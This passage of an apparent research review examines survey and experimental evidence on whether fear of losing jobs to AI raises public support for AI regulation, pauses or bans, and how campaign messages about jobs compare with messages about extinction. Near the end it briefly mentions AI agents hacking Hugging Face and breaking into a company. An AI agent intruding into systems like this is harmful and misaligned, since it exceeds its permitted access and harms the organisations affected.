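| All subjects and countries | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
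| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6* | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg describe the preference for safety as holding across countries, but in India and China it is small and falls just short of statistical significance. It is significant in both countries if the answers are unweighted. In the United States, respondents chose safety in about 65% of the pairs that set it against innovation.

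The workplace introduction mentioned AI replacing people in call centers, warehouses, accounting, translation and programming, and concern that "AI could replace many jobs and disrupt labor markets". The preference for safety was about as strong here as in policing, where the introduction mentioned bias and privacy, and slightly weaker than in warfare. Reading about job loss evidently didn't make people favor safety unusually strongly. The comparison is rough because, unlike experiments that raise only worry about jobs, it involves three subjects that differ in many other ways.

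The workplace was also the only subject on which people did not clearly prefer government rules to rules from technology firms. If fear for jobs made people want the state to step in, that preference should have been at least as strong for the workplace as for policing. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept more private authority at work because companies are the main users of AI there. People who fear layoffs may also doubt that a government would prevent them.

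The word "safety" is ambiguous in the workplace questions. Job loss was the only harm the introduction mentioned, so respondents could easily have read "people's safety against AI harms" as protection from layoffs. A respondent who chose safety for that reason was asking for job protection, not for tests of frontier models.

The survey came closest to measuring respondents' worry about their own jobs with two questions just before the workplace proposals. Respondents first answered "do you think you will be personally affected by AI" in the workplace, on a scale from "not affected at all" to "very much affected". Everyone except those who said "not affected at all" then answered "do you think the effect will be primarily positive or negative?", on a scale from "always positive" to "always negative".

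People who expected AI to affect them negatively at work preferred safety over innovation more strongly than people who expected a positive effect, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted before collecting the data. They describe the first group as seeing AI as "personally consequential", but the comparison uses only the second question, so it separates people who expect harm from people who expect benefit. Someone who expects AI to transform her job for the better falls in the second group.

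This is some evidence that people who worry about their own jobs also tend to want safety, but the same pattern appeared for policing and warfare. People who expect AI to harm them at work may expect it to do harm everywhere. And if respondents took workplace "safety" to mean job protection, the result could just mean that people who fear for their jobs want them protected.

Lundgren and Tallberg could use the same data to check whether people who expected harm at work also favored safety more strongly in warfare, where saving jobs isn't the goal. They would need to account for how much harm people expected from military AI. A link that remained would be better evidence that worry about their own jobs leads people to support protection from other dangers.

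### Perceived risk and support for regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg also used a regression to study who agreed most strongly that "AI requires regulation". Respondents answered that question at the start of the survey, before reading anything about job loss. The statement could refer to any regulation of any AI.

The regression's measure of perceived risk was the question "do you think that AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society?", with seven answers from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". A coefficient here is the difference in average support, on the seven-point support scale, between one group and a comparison group alike in country and the other characteristics in the analysis. The stars printed beside the coefficients don't match the significance levels stated in the paper, so the ranges below come from the standard errors.

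| Group | Comparison group | Difference in support | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| See AI as a risk | See AI as an opportunity | +0.63 | 0.49 to 0.78 |
| See AI as neither | See AI as an opportunity | −0.21 | −0.35 to −0.07 |
| Professionals and managers | Not in the labor force | −0.08 | −0.24 to 0.08 |
| Skilled non-manual workers | Not in the labor force | −0.01 | −0.16 to 0.15 |
| Manual workers | Not in the labor force | −0.09 | −0.25 to 0.08 |
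| Aged 65 and over | Aged 18–34 | +0.60 | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| High education | Low education | +0.66 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| High income | Low income | +0.62 | 0.49 to 0.76 |
| High trust in technology firms | Low trust in technology firms | +0.13 | −0.02 to 0.29 |

People who saw AI as a risk supported regulation more than people who saw it as an opportunity, and the gap was about as large as the gap between people with high and low incomes. A tendency to agree with survey questions can't easily explain this, because the risk question offered two opposite answers, risk and opportunity. But support didn't rise steadily with perceived risk. It was lowest among people who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity, perhaps because some of them had no opinion and chose the middle answer to both questions.

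That dip helps explain why the overall correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11. China also lowers the correlation, since people there were the most optimistic about AI and the most supportive of regulating it. These views are compatible, because a person who expects great things from AI may want rules so that it turns out well.

Respondents rated how predictable they considered "the consequences of AI" for human society. Those who found them less predictable preferred safety over innovation more strongly in the experiment, yet they were slightly less likely to agree that AI requires regulation (a correlation of −0.07). Wanting more regulation and wanting it to focus on safety are evidently separate opinions. Some people who think no one can foresee what AI will do may also doubt that regulators can control it.

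The risk question may already include worry about jobs. It was about risk to "human society", and someone who expects mass unemployment could reasonably answer that AI is usually a risk. Suppose that 40% of the people who saw AI as a risk were thinking of jobs. The published coefficient, an average difference of 0.63 points, would be the same whether the extra support for regulation came only from the other 60%, who would have to be about 1.06 points more supportive than the optimists, or only from the 40%, who would have to be about 1.6 points more supportive.

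*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which survey answers depend on which others. It found that support for legal requirements on AI also depends on people's opinion of existing rules. Whether respondents considered European Union regulation appropriate was among the strongest predictors. This leaves much unexplained, because thinking that current rules are inadequate is close to wanting stricter ones. Fear for jobs or fear of catastrophe could lead people to find the current rules inadequate.

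### Occupation as a stand-in for job worry

None of the three occupational groups differed significantly from people outside the labor force in support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg think this suggests that concerns about job displacement are "broadly shared rather than concentrated in specific groups". They did not plan this regression in advance and call it exploratory.

The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the regression compares occupations' support for regulation, not their concern about jobs. Support would be equal if every occupation were equally worried, but also if some were much more worried than others and job worry had no effect on support. The paper's interpretation assumes that job worry raises support for regulation, but a study would need to show that.

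Occupation is too weakly related to job worry to settle the question. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, white-collar workers were only 10 percentage points more likely than blue-collar workers to be concerned about their own jobs. Even if this concern raised support for regulation by a full point on the seven-point scale, considerably more than the 0.63 points associated with seeing AI as a risk, white-collar workers would be only 0.1 points more supportive on average. The margin of error on each occupational coefficient is about 0.16 points, so the regression could easily miss that difference.

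The categories are also broad. The researchers combined 12 possible answers into four groups. Professionals and managers form one group, so a translator probably counts the same as a surgeon, although the survey describes translation as work that AI is taking over. The comparison group, people outside the labor force, probably includes both students, who may worry about finding a first job, and pensioners, who have no job to lose.

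The regression also compares people with the same education, income and perception of AI's risks. If a translator considers AI risky *because* it threatens her work, comparing her with a surgeon who considers it equally risky leaves out much of her job's effect on her support for regulation.

Asking people about their own jobs avoids most of these problems. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, and measured how likely workers thought AI was to automate their jobs. Google DeepMind, which builds frontier AI and employs Jacobs, supported the survey. Workers who saw a greater threat would accept a smaller guaranteed income to leave their jobs. The amount was lower by 2 to 4 percentage points of their salary for each standard deviation (the typical spread of answers around the average) of perceived threat.

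Jacobs also found that what people value in their work, such as purpose, company, status or pay, varies little between white-collar and blue-collar workers. Occupation is therefore a poor guide to how much losing a job would hurt beyond the lost wages. Among people who value work for more than pay, those who expected AI to harm employment in their industry became especially likely to see the political system as "rigged". That view could reduce support for regulation as easily as raise it, because people may expect a rigged system to produce rules that favor AI companies.

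Worry about jobs may well be widely shared. In Quinnipiac's poll, white-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer job opportunities, though they differed more in how much they worried about their own jobs.

Occupation did seem to matter in combination with other advantages. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. The American poll suggests that professionals are more worried about their own jobs. If that worry made people put safety first, the elite group should have had the stronger preference for safety. But high earners can better afford to lose a job and may expect to profit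 from AI.

Part of this difference between elites and others may come from country rather than class. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with 13% to 14% of the American, British and German samples. People in India and China also had the weakest preference for safety, so high earners pooled across countries would tend to care less about it even if rich and poor agreed within every country. The paper doesn't mention adjusting this comparison for country.

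### Slowing AI down or banning it

A smaller American survey asked about measures much closer to a pause or a ban. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organization, questioned 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 for a supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, report recruiting respondents through several commercial panels and matching the sample to the census by age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

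The most relevant statement was "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". The Sentience Institute reported 63% support. This probably overstates support among all adults, because Pauketat and colleagues excluded respondents with no opinion from the calculation.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* used the same data to examine who supported a slowdown and who supported bans. Its slowdown measure covers government regulation and public campaigns to slow AI development. Its ban measure combines the statement above with global bans on sentient AI and on data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human systems. Both measures are much closer to the Sanders-Casar bill than is the statement that AI requires regulation, but neither includes testing or licensing.

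The coefficients below are standardized. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor were half a standard deviation more supportive than otherwise similar people. The researchers first ran the regressions with three kinds of trust and then added perceived risk. Both versions account for demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI.

| Predictor | Slowdown, trust only | Slowdown, with risk | Bans, trust only | Bans, with risk |
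|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Share of variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both banning AI and slowing it down. Each extra point on the seven-point risk scale went with about 0.6 points more support for bans and 0.5 points more for slowing down. People who distrusted AI companies were more likely to support bans, but that link disappeared once the regression included perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly by changing how dangerous people think AI is. However, among people who saw equal risk, those who trusted companies more were still more likely to oppose a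 slowdown.

People who said they trusted governments were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and of banning it (−0.20), because they also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself. Among people with similar trust in AI companies and AI, those who trusted governments more tended to be more supportive. An advocacy group that sought supporters among people who trust the government would therefore tend to find people less inclined to slow AI down.

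The study did not include worry about job loss as a predictor. Its risk measure averages agreement with four statements, one that AI is likely to cause human extinction and three that robots or AIs may be harmful to "me personally", to people in the United States and to future generations. None is about work, but someone who expects to lose a job to AI could agree that it may harm them personally, and someone who expects mass unemployment could agree that it may harm people in the United States. So the average can't separate fear of extinction from fear of more ordinary harms such as job loss.

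The data are public, so researchers could analyze the extinction statement separately from the other three. If only the extinction statement predicted support for bans, job worry would be a less likely explanation. If the statement about personal harm still predicted support among people equally worried about extinction, job worry would be one possible reason, along with fear of scams, surveillance or dangerous robots.

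Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for bans in the AIMS survey, but 0.11 with support for regulation in general in the seven-country survey. Part of the difference is probably due to the policies themselves, since people who consider AI a great opportunity can easily agree that it needs some regulation but have little reason to want it slowed or banned. The surveys also differ in country and year, and the AIMS risk measure is more reliable because it uses four questions instead of one.

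The habit of agreeing could also raise the AIMS correlations. Two of the slowdown statements allow a rough check, because one supports government regulation that slows AI and the other opposes it. On a seven-point scale, consistent respondents' average answers to the two would add up to 8. The actual averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so respondents leaned toward agreement by an average of only about 0.15 points per statement. This suggests that agreement bias added little to the average level of support for a slowdown. The correlations could still be inflated, because some individuals may have leaned much further toward agreement while others leaned the opposite way.

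The AIMS answers date from mid-2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. The median respondent already expected AI with "general intelligence" within two years, according to the Sentience Institute, so a ban wouldn't have seemed like a measure for the distant future. Fear for one's own job was somewhat less common then than now, according to Quinnipiac's polls. If the survey were repeated today, more of those who agreed that AI may harm them personally might be thinking of their work.

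## Experiments that raise fear of job loss and measure policy views

If people randomly assigned to read about job losses then support a rule clearly more than a control group does, the reading caused the difference. Random assignment balances the groups even on traits the survey didn't measure, which a regression can't adjust for.

Fear of job loss may not explain the reading's effect, though. An article about AI replacing lawyers may also convince readers that AI is more powerful than they thought, which could make even a retired person with no job to lose want safety rules.

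An article about job loss may have only a small effect on average support for a rule, even if worrying about jobs strongly affects a person's support. Suppose that becoming worried raises a person's chance of supporting the rule from 40% to 60%, and that the article makes 10 of every 100 readers newly worried. Overall support would rise by only 2 points (0.10 × 20). An experiment would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Experiments on AI and jobs often have a few hundred per group, so a null result rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

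### Forecasts of when AI will take jobs

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether job losses that seem close alarm people more than distant ones. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or one of three groups that read a forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to be able to replace software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The year given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group.

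Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and rated their worry about job loss. They also said how much they supported several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation, money for retraining and more funding for AI research.

Together, the three forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Nearer dates generally did not increase concern or support for a basic income, limits on automation or retraining. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption.

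That explanation may be right, but the results don't establish that the 2060 forecast had a larger effect than the other two. Its effect was the only statistically significant one, which could easily happen by chance even if all three forecasts had the same true effect.

The policy finding also does not rule out a modest effect. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly 1,830 people read a forecast and 610 did not. On a yes-or-no question that split people evenly, the margin of error for the difference between readers and non-readers would be about 4.6 percentage points. The experiment would probably have missed an increase of 2 or 3 points in support for limiting automation.

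Limiting automation is the only policy on the list that would restrict AI, and the limits would apply to employers. Basic income and retraining would help people after they lose work. None of the questions covered tests for frontier models, so the experiment could not show whether fear caused by the forecast increased support for them.

Zhang had found much the same in three earlier experiments. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies that prepare workers for it, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019). Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's review of this research, *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), adds that some of her participants read about the risk to their own jobs instead of automation in general. The information changed what people believed about the risk, but not which policies they wanted.

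In an experiment in Spain, Aina Gallego and her colleagues gave people information about technological risks. According to a summary by Haslberger and colleagues, this increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. Menon and Zhang asked about both restrictions and benefits and found no increase in support for either. The two experiments differ in country, year, wording and technology, and any of these could explain the different results.

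People may react more to a question about slowing technology down because a worker who fears for her job may want to keep it, and a benefit or a training course is a poor substitute. Consistent with this, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found in a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians that people who saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers tended to favor policies that delay job loss over those that help workers adapt. This correlation doesn't show that seeing AI as a threat produced the preference.

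### News about one's own kind of work

In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025), political scientists Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko tested whether news about jobs changes support for AI regulation. Some participants read news about how technology would affect people who do routine, repetitive work, and others read about its effect on white-collar work that relies on thinking. A placebo group read neither. The researchers expected the news about jobs to increase support for regulation, and to increase it most among people who read about their own type of work.

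In their abstract, Heinrich and Witko describe the average response as "only modest", but people who knew more about technology reacted strongly to the news about AI, in the direction the two had predicted. The abstract gives no number for either result, but the two results are compatible. For example, if a fifth of the participants became 15 points more supportive and everyone else's support stayed the same, the average would rise by 3 points.

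Of the experiments on American-style news about jobs, Heinrich and Witko's is the most encouraging for an advocacy group that wants to talk about layoffs. But they randomly assigned only the news, and people who know a lot about technology are probably also better educated and more likely to do office work that AI can perform. These people may have reacted because they understood the news, because it described their own jobs, or because they already followed the debate and knew what regulation might involve. Teaching other people about AI wouldn't necessarily make them react the same way.

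Higher support for regulation in this experiment also does not imply support for frontier safety rules. Heinrich and Witko begin by observing that workers have often sought regulation to protect themselves from labor market threats. A participant who understood "regulation" this way would have been asking for limits on how employers use AI.

### Videos of AI doing a worker's own task

People who read that AI will affect office work can still think their own jobs are different. In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished manuscript from 2025, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig report trying to make the threat harder to dismiss by showing workers a video of a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation.

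Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, write that the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution. Their summary doesn't include the size or direction of the effect. Support for restrictions probably rose, since they cite the video experiment as an example of research in which people worried about themselves, and contrast that research with their own findings, which point to concern for society as a whole.

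If support did rise, the result resembles the Spanish one. Workers who see a machine do their job want to restrict the machine, but they don't ask for more redistribution. This could be partly because many of the workers most exposed to AI are well paid and would lose from redistribution. In Western Europe, people in occupations more exposed to AI support redistribution less, according to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*.

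An automation tax would make it more expensive to replace a worker, so it would obviously appeal to someone who has just watched her own replacement, but it would do nothing about a model that could help make a bioweapon. "AI regulation" is broader and could include testing, but out of the same self-interest, a worker would think first of rules that keep AI out of her workplace.

### Using ChatGPT instead of watching it

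Unlike watching a video, using ChatGPT made people less fearful in a British experiment in July 2023. Haslberger and colleagues had YouGov recruit 1,041 working-age adults who had ChatGPT accounts. All of them were asked to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers randomly assigned 504 of them to use ChatGPT and the other 537 to work without it.

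The survey took about 28 minutes. Participants earned twice YouGov's usual rate, and the top 10% of each group earned a bonus, which gave them a reason to take the tasks seriously. After the tasks, they answered the questions below.

| Question | People who used ChatGPT, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Likely to lose job to AI, software or a robot within five years | No significant difference |
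| Likely to lose job within five years for lack of technological skills | No significant difference |
| "People like me are likely to benefit from AI"; AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 5 to 8 points more likely to agree |
| Government should put limits on certain kinds of AI; AI seriously threatens humanity | 7 to 10 points less likely to agree |
| Government should ensure training for everyone who wants it | More supportive |
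| Government should ensure jobs for all and a decent living for the unemployed | Slightly more supportive, at the edge of significance |

ChatGPT didn't raise job worry, so this experiment can't show what higher job worry would do. It does show that support for limiting AI can fall by several points while job worry stays about the same. The belief that AI threatens humanity also fell, and both could have fallen because people came away with a better opinion of AI in general. CBS's polls couldn't separate general pessimism about AI from job worry, but this result is more evidence that such pessimism has its own effect on support for limits.

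People who used ChatGPT also became more supportive of government help for workers, even though they didn't feel more at risk. Haslberger and colleagues think these participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who wouldn't. If so, concern for other people's jobs led them to want training and benefits, not limits on AI. The researchers proposed this explanation after their original hypotheses failed and did not test it directly.

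The results for people without a university degree come closer to testing the effect of job worry. In this subgroup, 14% of those who had used ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their jobs to someone with better technological skills, compared with 6% of the control group. Yet using ChatGPT seemed to make this subgroup, too, less favorable to government limits on AI. The researchers compared many subgroups, however, so a difference in worry of this size could have appeared in one of them by chance. People who fear losing their jobs to a more skilled colleague, rather than to AI itself, also have more reason to learn to use AI than to restrict it.

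The result is also hard to extend to everyone because all the participants had signed up for ChatGPT, although 23% said they never used it and only 30% used it weekly. People who had avoided it entirely might have been more impressed, or more alarmed. Relatively few people in either group expected to lose their jobs. With about 10% of the control group worried, the experiment could have missed a true change of less than roughly 4 points.

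In a smaller experiment, Manschein (2023) had 199 participants chat freely with ChatGPT and 226 watch an informational video about generative AI, and compared them with a control group of 327. Neither experience changed support for redistribution, though some populist attitudes increased. The video explained AI in general instead of showing it do the viewer's own task. The experiment would have needed a question about restricting AI to show whether seeing one's own task makes a difference, because the occupation-specific videos didn't change support for redistribution either.

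### Choosing which algorithm to prohibit

Researchers can also vary what an AI system would do to jobs, without trying to change how afraid people are. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment with 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India. Each participant saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The descriptions varied at random in seven ways, including whether people like the participant would face unemployment, whether new jobs would appear, how the algorithm handled private data, and whether it discriminated.

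The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance that participants chose to prohibit an algorithm. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | High risk of unemployment | Creates new jobs | Violates privacy | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3* | +9 |
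| China | +7 | −13 | +9* | +4* |
| India | +7 | −7* | +8 | +2* |

The unemployment figure for India is for a "somewhat high" risk. In every country, a threat to participants' jobs made them more likely to prohibit an algorithm. Algorithms that threatened jobs were no more likely than others to discriminate or leak data, so the effect came from the threat itself.

A promise of new jobs roughly canceled the effect of the unemployment threat. In Germany, an algorithm that put people like the participant at high risk of unemployment but also created jobs would be about 2 points more likely to face prohibition than one that did neither (15 − 13). In Britain, it would be 3 points less likely. Ehret finds this notable because the new jobs would go to society as a whole, while the unemployment would hit people like the participant. This matters for campaigners because AI companies can answer a message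 about layoffs with one about new kinds of work.

Ehret also estimated how people would treat algorithms that combined several features. An algorithm that violated privacy, discriminated, made decisions no one could understand and chose between people and money was about as likely as average, or more likely, to face prohibition, even if it threatened no jobs and created new ones. An algorithm with none of these faults was no more likely than average to face prohibition, even if it threatened jobs and created none. He concludes that ethical harm vastly outweighs economic benefit.

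The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets four ethical features against two economic ones. The effects of individual features look more alike. Privacy mattered more than unemployment in Germany, by 22 points to 15, but the gaps in Britain, China and India were only 1 to 3 points. With fewer than 200 people per country on average, gaps that small could be due to chance. In Chile, unemployment clearly mattered and privacy didn't.

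Ehret's participants had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, so the results don't show how many people want to prohibit any of them. Participants also rated their approval of each algorithm, without having to choose, and the pattern was similar. The samples came from opt-in panels and online work platforms, and the Indian sample was mostly young, urban, educated and male.

This is the clearest evidence that job loss can cause people to want AI restricted. But participants wanted to prohibit the algorithm that threatened their jobs, while frontier safety rules address other dangers, such as AI escaping human control or helping someone kill thousands of people. Fear of job loss would have to make people want protection from those dangers too. No algorithm in the experiment posed them, so participants never had to weigh them against losing their jobs.

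Ehret's publicly available data could provide a partial test. Some algorithms were impossible for anyone to understand, which is closer to a safety problem than leaking data is. If this opacity increased participants' opposition more when the algorithm also threatened their jobs, job worry would be making them less tolerant of other risks. If it increased opposition by the same amount either way, the two concerns would be adding to opposition independently.

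### Why a demonstration might do more than a forecast

Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not change support for limits on automation, while the videos that Anelli and his co-authors made apparently changed support for restrictions. People have to trust an expert about the future to accept a forecast, and most have heard such predictions before. Someone told that AI will replace teachers can think of many things a teacher does that a machine can't, but a teacher will find it harder to dispute a video of AI marking an essay.

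Little evidence supports this explanation. The two experiments differed in much more than the kind of message, and no one has randomly assigned participants from the same sample to a forecast or a video. Zhang found earlier that information about participants' own occupations changed their beliefs but not their policy preferences, which suggests that relevance to one's own job isn't enough to change policy views. If the videos did work better, it may be because participants saw the machine perform the task.

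The British experiment suggests that fear of job loss also depends on whether people control the AI. Someone who watches a video sees AI do her work without her, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT to fix an email is still doing the work and may conclude that AI makes her more valuable. Haslberger and colleagues also used generic office tasks, so a nurse or an electrician would have learned little about the threat to her own job.

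Jacobs found that in Denmark, and especially in India, workers who actively used AI saw a greater threat to their own jobs but a smaller threat to society. Using AI may not be the cause, since the people who use it most may have the most exposed jobs. Still, a demonstration of AI could in principle make a worker more afraid for her own job but less afraid of AI in general. She might then support an automation tax more and a pause less.

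An experiment could test whether fear of job loss changes policy views by randomly assigning people to read a forecast, watch a video of AI doing their own main task, watch a video of it doing someone else's, or use AI themselves. Comparing responses to the two videos would separate the effect of a personal threat from the effect of learning what AI can do. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, which was on a conference program in April 2026, describes a related design that corrects people's beliefs about the risk to their own jobs. The correction should reassure some people and alarm others, so this design could also show whether support for a policy falls when worry falls.

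### Ceilings, weak messages and old fieldwork

Job worry may already be so common that an experiment can't raise it much. This is plausible for worry about the national outlook, since 70% of Americans already expected fewer jobs in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll. It is a poor explanation for people's worry about their own jobs, which a message has plenty of room to raise. At the end of 2025, the average American worker put the chance of losing a job to generative AI within two years at 20%, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026).

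Menon and Zhang's forecasts raised concern, so a ceiling on worry can't explain why policy preferences stayed the same. A ceiling on support is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because later in 2024 a pessimistic political narrative about AI and jobs raised demand for political intervention. Ceilings would be a more serious problem in an experiment on testing before release, because large majorities already support it.

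Weak messages are a better explanation. The treatment added only a few paragraphs to everything people had already heard about AI, and by March 2024 the control group had been hearing about ChatGPT for more than a year. Researchers were in effect testing whether one more warning would change the views of people who had already read many. Haslberger and colleagues note that only giving people information often fails to change their behavior, even where real experience of the technology does.

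Their own experiment shows that opinions on AI can change. Half an hour of tasks made people 7 to 10 points less likely to favor government limits or to see AI as a threat to humanity, in a sample less than half the size of Menon and Zhang's. A stronger message about jobs might therefore have had a visible effect. *AI labor politics* summarizes the research as showing that AI, like industrial robots, does not generate a "rage against the machine", and cites Menon and Zhang's experiment as part of the evidence, but that experiment rules out only a large reaction to a short forecast.

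The fieldwork may also be out of date. Ehret's dates from 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, and the British experiment ran in July 2023. The papers by Heinrich and Witko and by Anelli and his co-authors appeared in 2025, before AI agents hacked Hugging Face. Quinnipiac's polls show that people's worry about their own jobs has also grown since then. People who have since seen colleagues lose work may find a forecast of job losses easier to believe, and people who try a current AI system may be less reassured than the British participants were.

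It is harder to say whether the events of 2026 strengthened the link between worry about jobs and support for safety rules. News of AI agents breaking into a company may only have given people a separate reason to want testing. Or it may have made both dangers seem to come from the same reckless companies, so that a reminder of one increases concern about the other. Repeating the older experiments with the same questions about basic income and retraining wouldn't show which explanation is right.

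### The policies that participants rated

The published descriptions of these experiments include no question about testing before release, licensing, or a pause in frontier AI development. The closest policies they include are slowing technological change (in Spain), "AI regulation" (in the two 2025 papers), limits on "some forms of AI" (in Britain), and banning one of two algorithms (in Ehret's five countries). A worker could favor all of these policies just to protect her job.

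Future experiments could deal with this by asking about two rules that job worry should affect differently, such as a tax on companies that replace workers and a requirement to test models for bioweapons knowledge before release. If a video about job loss raised support for the tax alone, participants would be protecting their jobs. If it raised support for both, job worry would also be increasing support for safety rules, and questions about anger, distrust of AI companies and fear of catastrophe could help show how.

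## Campaign messages about jobs tested against messages about extinction

The experiments on job loss did not compare it with extinction, so they can't show which danger advocates of frontier AI regulation should warn people about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala, Jai Bhambra and Rowan Emslie, reports that Americans found messages about jobs and children more compelling than messages about human extinction. The paper advises campaigners to start with jobs and children.

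All four work for organizations with a stake in that advice. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that uses media and data to "create urgency" about AI. Bhambra is at Blue State, a campaign agency, and Emslie is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Organizations that produce messages benefit from a finding that the right messages can mobilize the public. But they have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, since they consider the danger real and want laws that reduce it.

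### Ranking eighteen messages

The test surveyed 1,063 Americans from five online panels on October 20 and 21, 2025. It compared 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Each person saw each message about three times (15 × 4 / 18 = 3.3).

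| Theme | Average result | Groups that were more receptive |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | High, with the least variation | Women; people aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often least compelling | People aged 25–34 |
| Mental health | More often least compelling | People aged 35–44 |
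| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18–24, who ranked it fourth of six |

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it was worst or second-worst for most groups, and people aged 18 to 24 put it above two other themes. That age group probably included little more than 100 people, so its ranking is uncertain.

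Weapons of mass destruction, one of the two themes about catastrophe, also did reasonably well. Trippenbach and colleagues think that worries about global security at the time raised this theme's score and that inflation and living costs raised the score for jobs, so either result could change with the news.

Each theme's average depends on only three messages, so one weak message can pull it down. In the mental health theme, a message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality did badly and lowered the average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

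The scores show only how the messages performed against each other. Every question produces one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" choice, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to roughly zero, and some theme must come last even if it is moving. Suppose a jobs message would lead 12% of readers to sign a petition and an extinction message would lead 10%. Jobs would rank higher if respondents judged this correctly, but the ranking would be the same if the figures were 2% and 0%. Researchers would need a control group that read no message to tell these cases apart.

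An average score can also hide a committed minority. If 20% of people who saw an extinction message chose it as the most compelling and 60% chose it as the least, it would score far below a jobs message that 30% chose as the most compelling and 20% as the least. But a small part of the public can start a movement, and the 20% who chose the extinction message might be more willing to volunteer their time than the 30% who chose the jobs message.

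The high score for jobs doesn't show that respondents feared losing their own. Respondents aged 65 and over with adult children were among the most receptive, and most people that age have retired. They may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren. Trippenbach and colleagues instead argue that economic pressure makes the threat to jobs feel "immediate and personal".

A bigger problem for a campaign about jobs is that participants in the focus groups cared deeply about work but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker who finds a message about layoffs compelling may therefore take a course without ever contacting a legislator.

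The test also did not measure support for any rule. Respondents compared messages, and the paper reports no question on testing, licensing, a pause or regulation in general. A higher score for messages about jobs is compatible with more support for frontier safety rules, more support for unemployment pay, or no change in anyone's views on policy.

### Concern about AI in five countries

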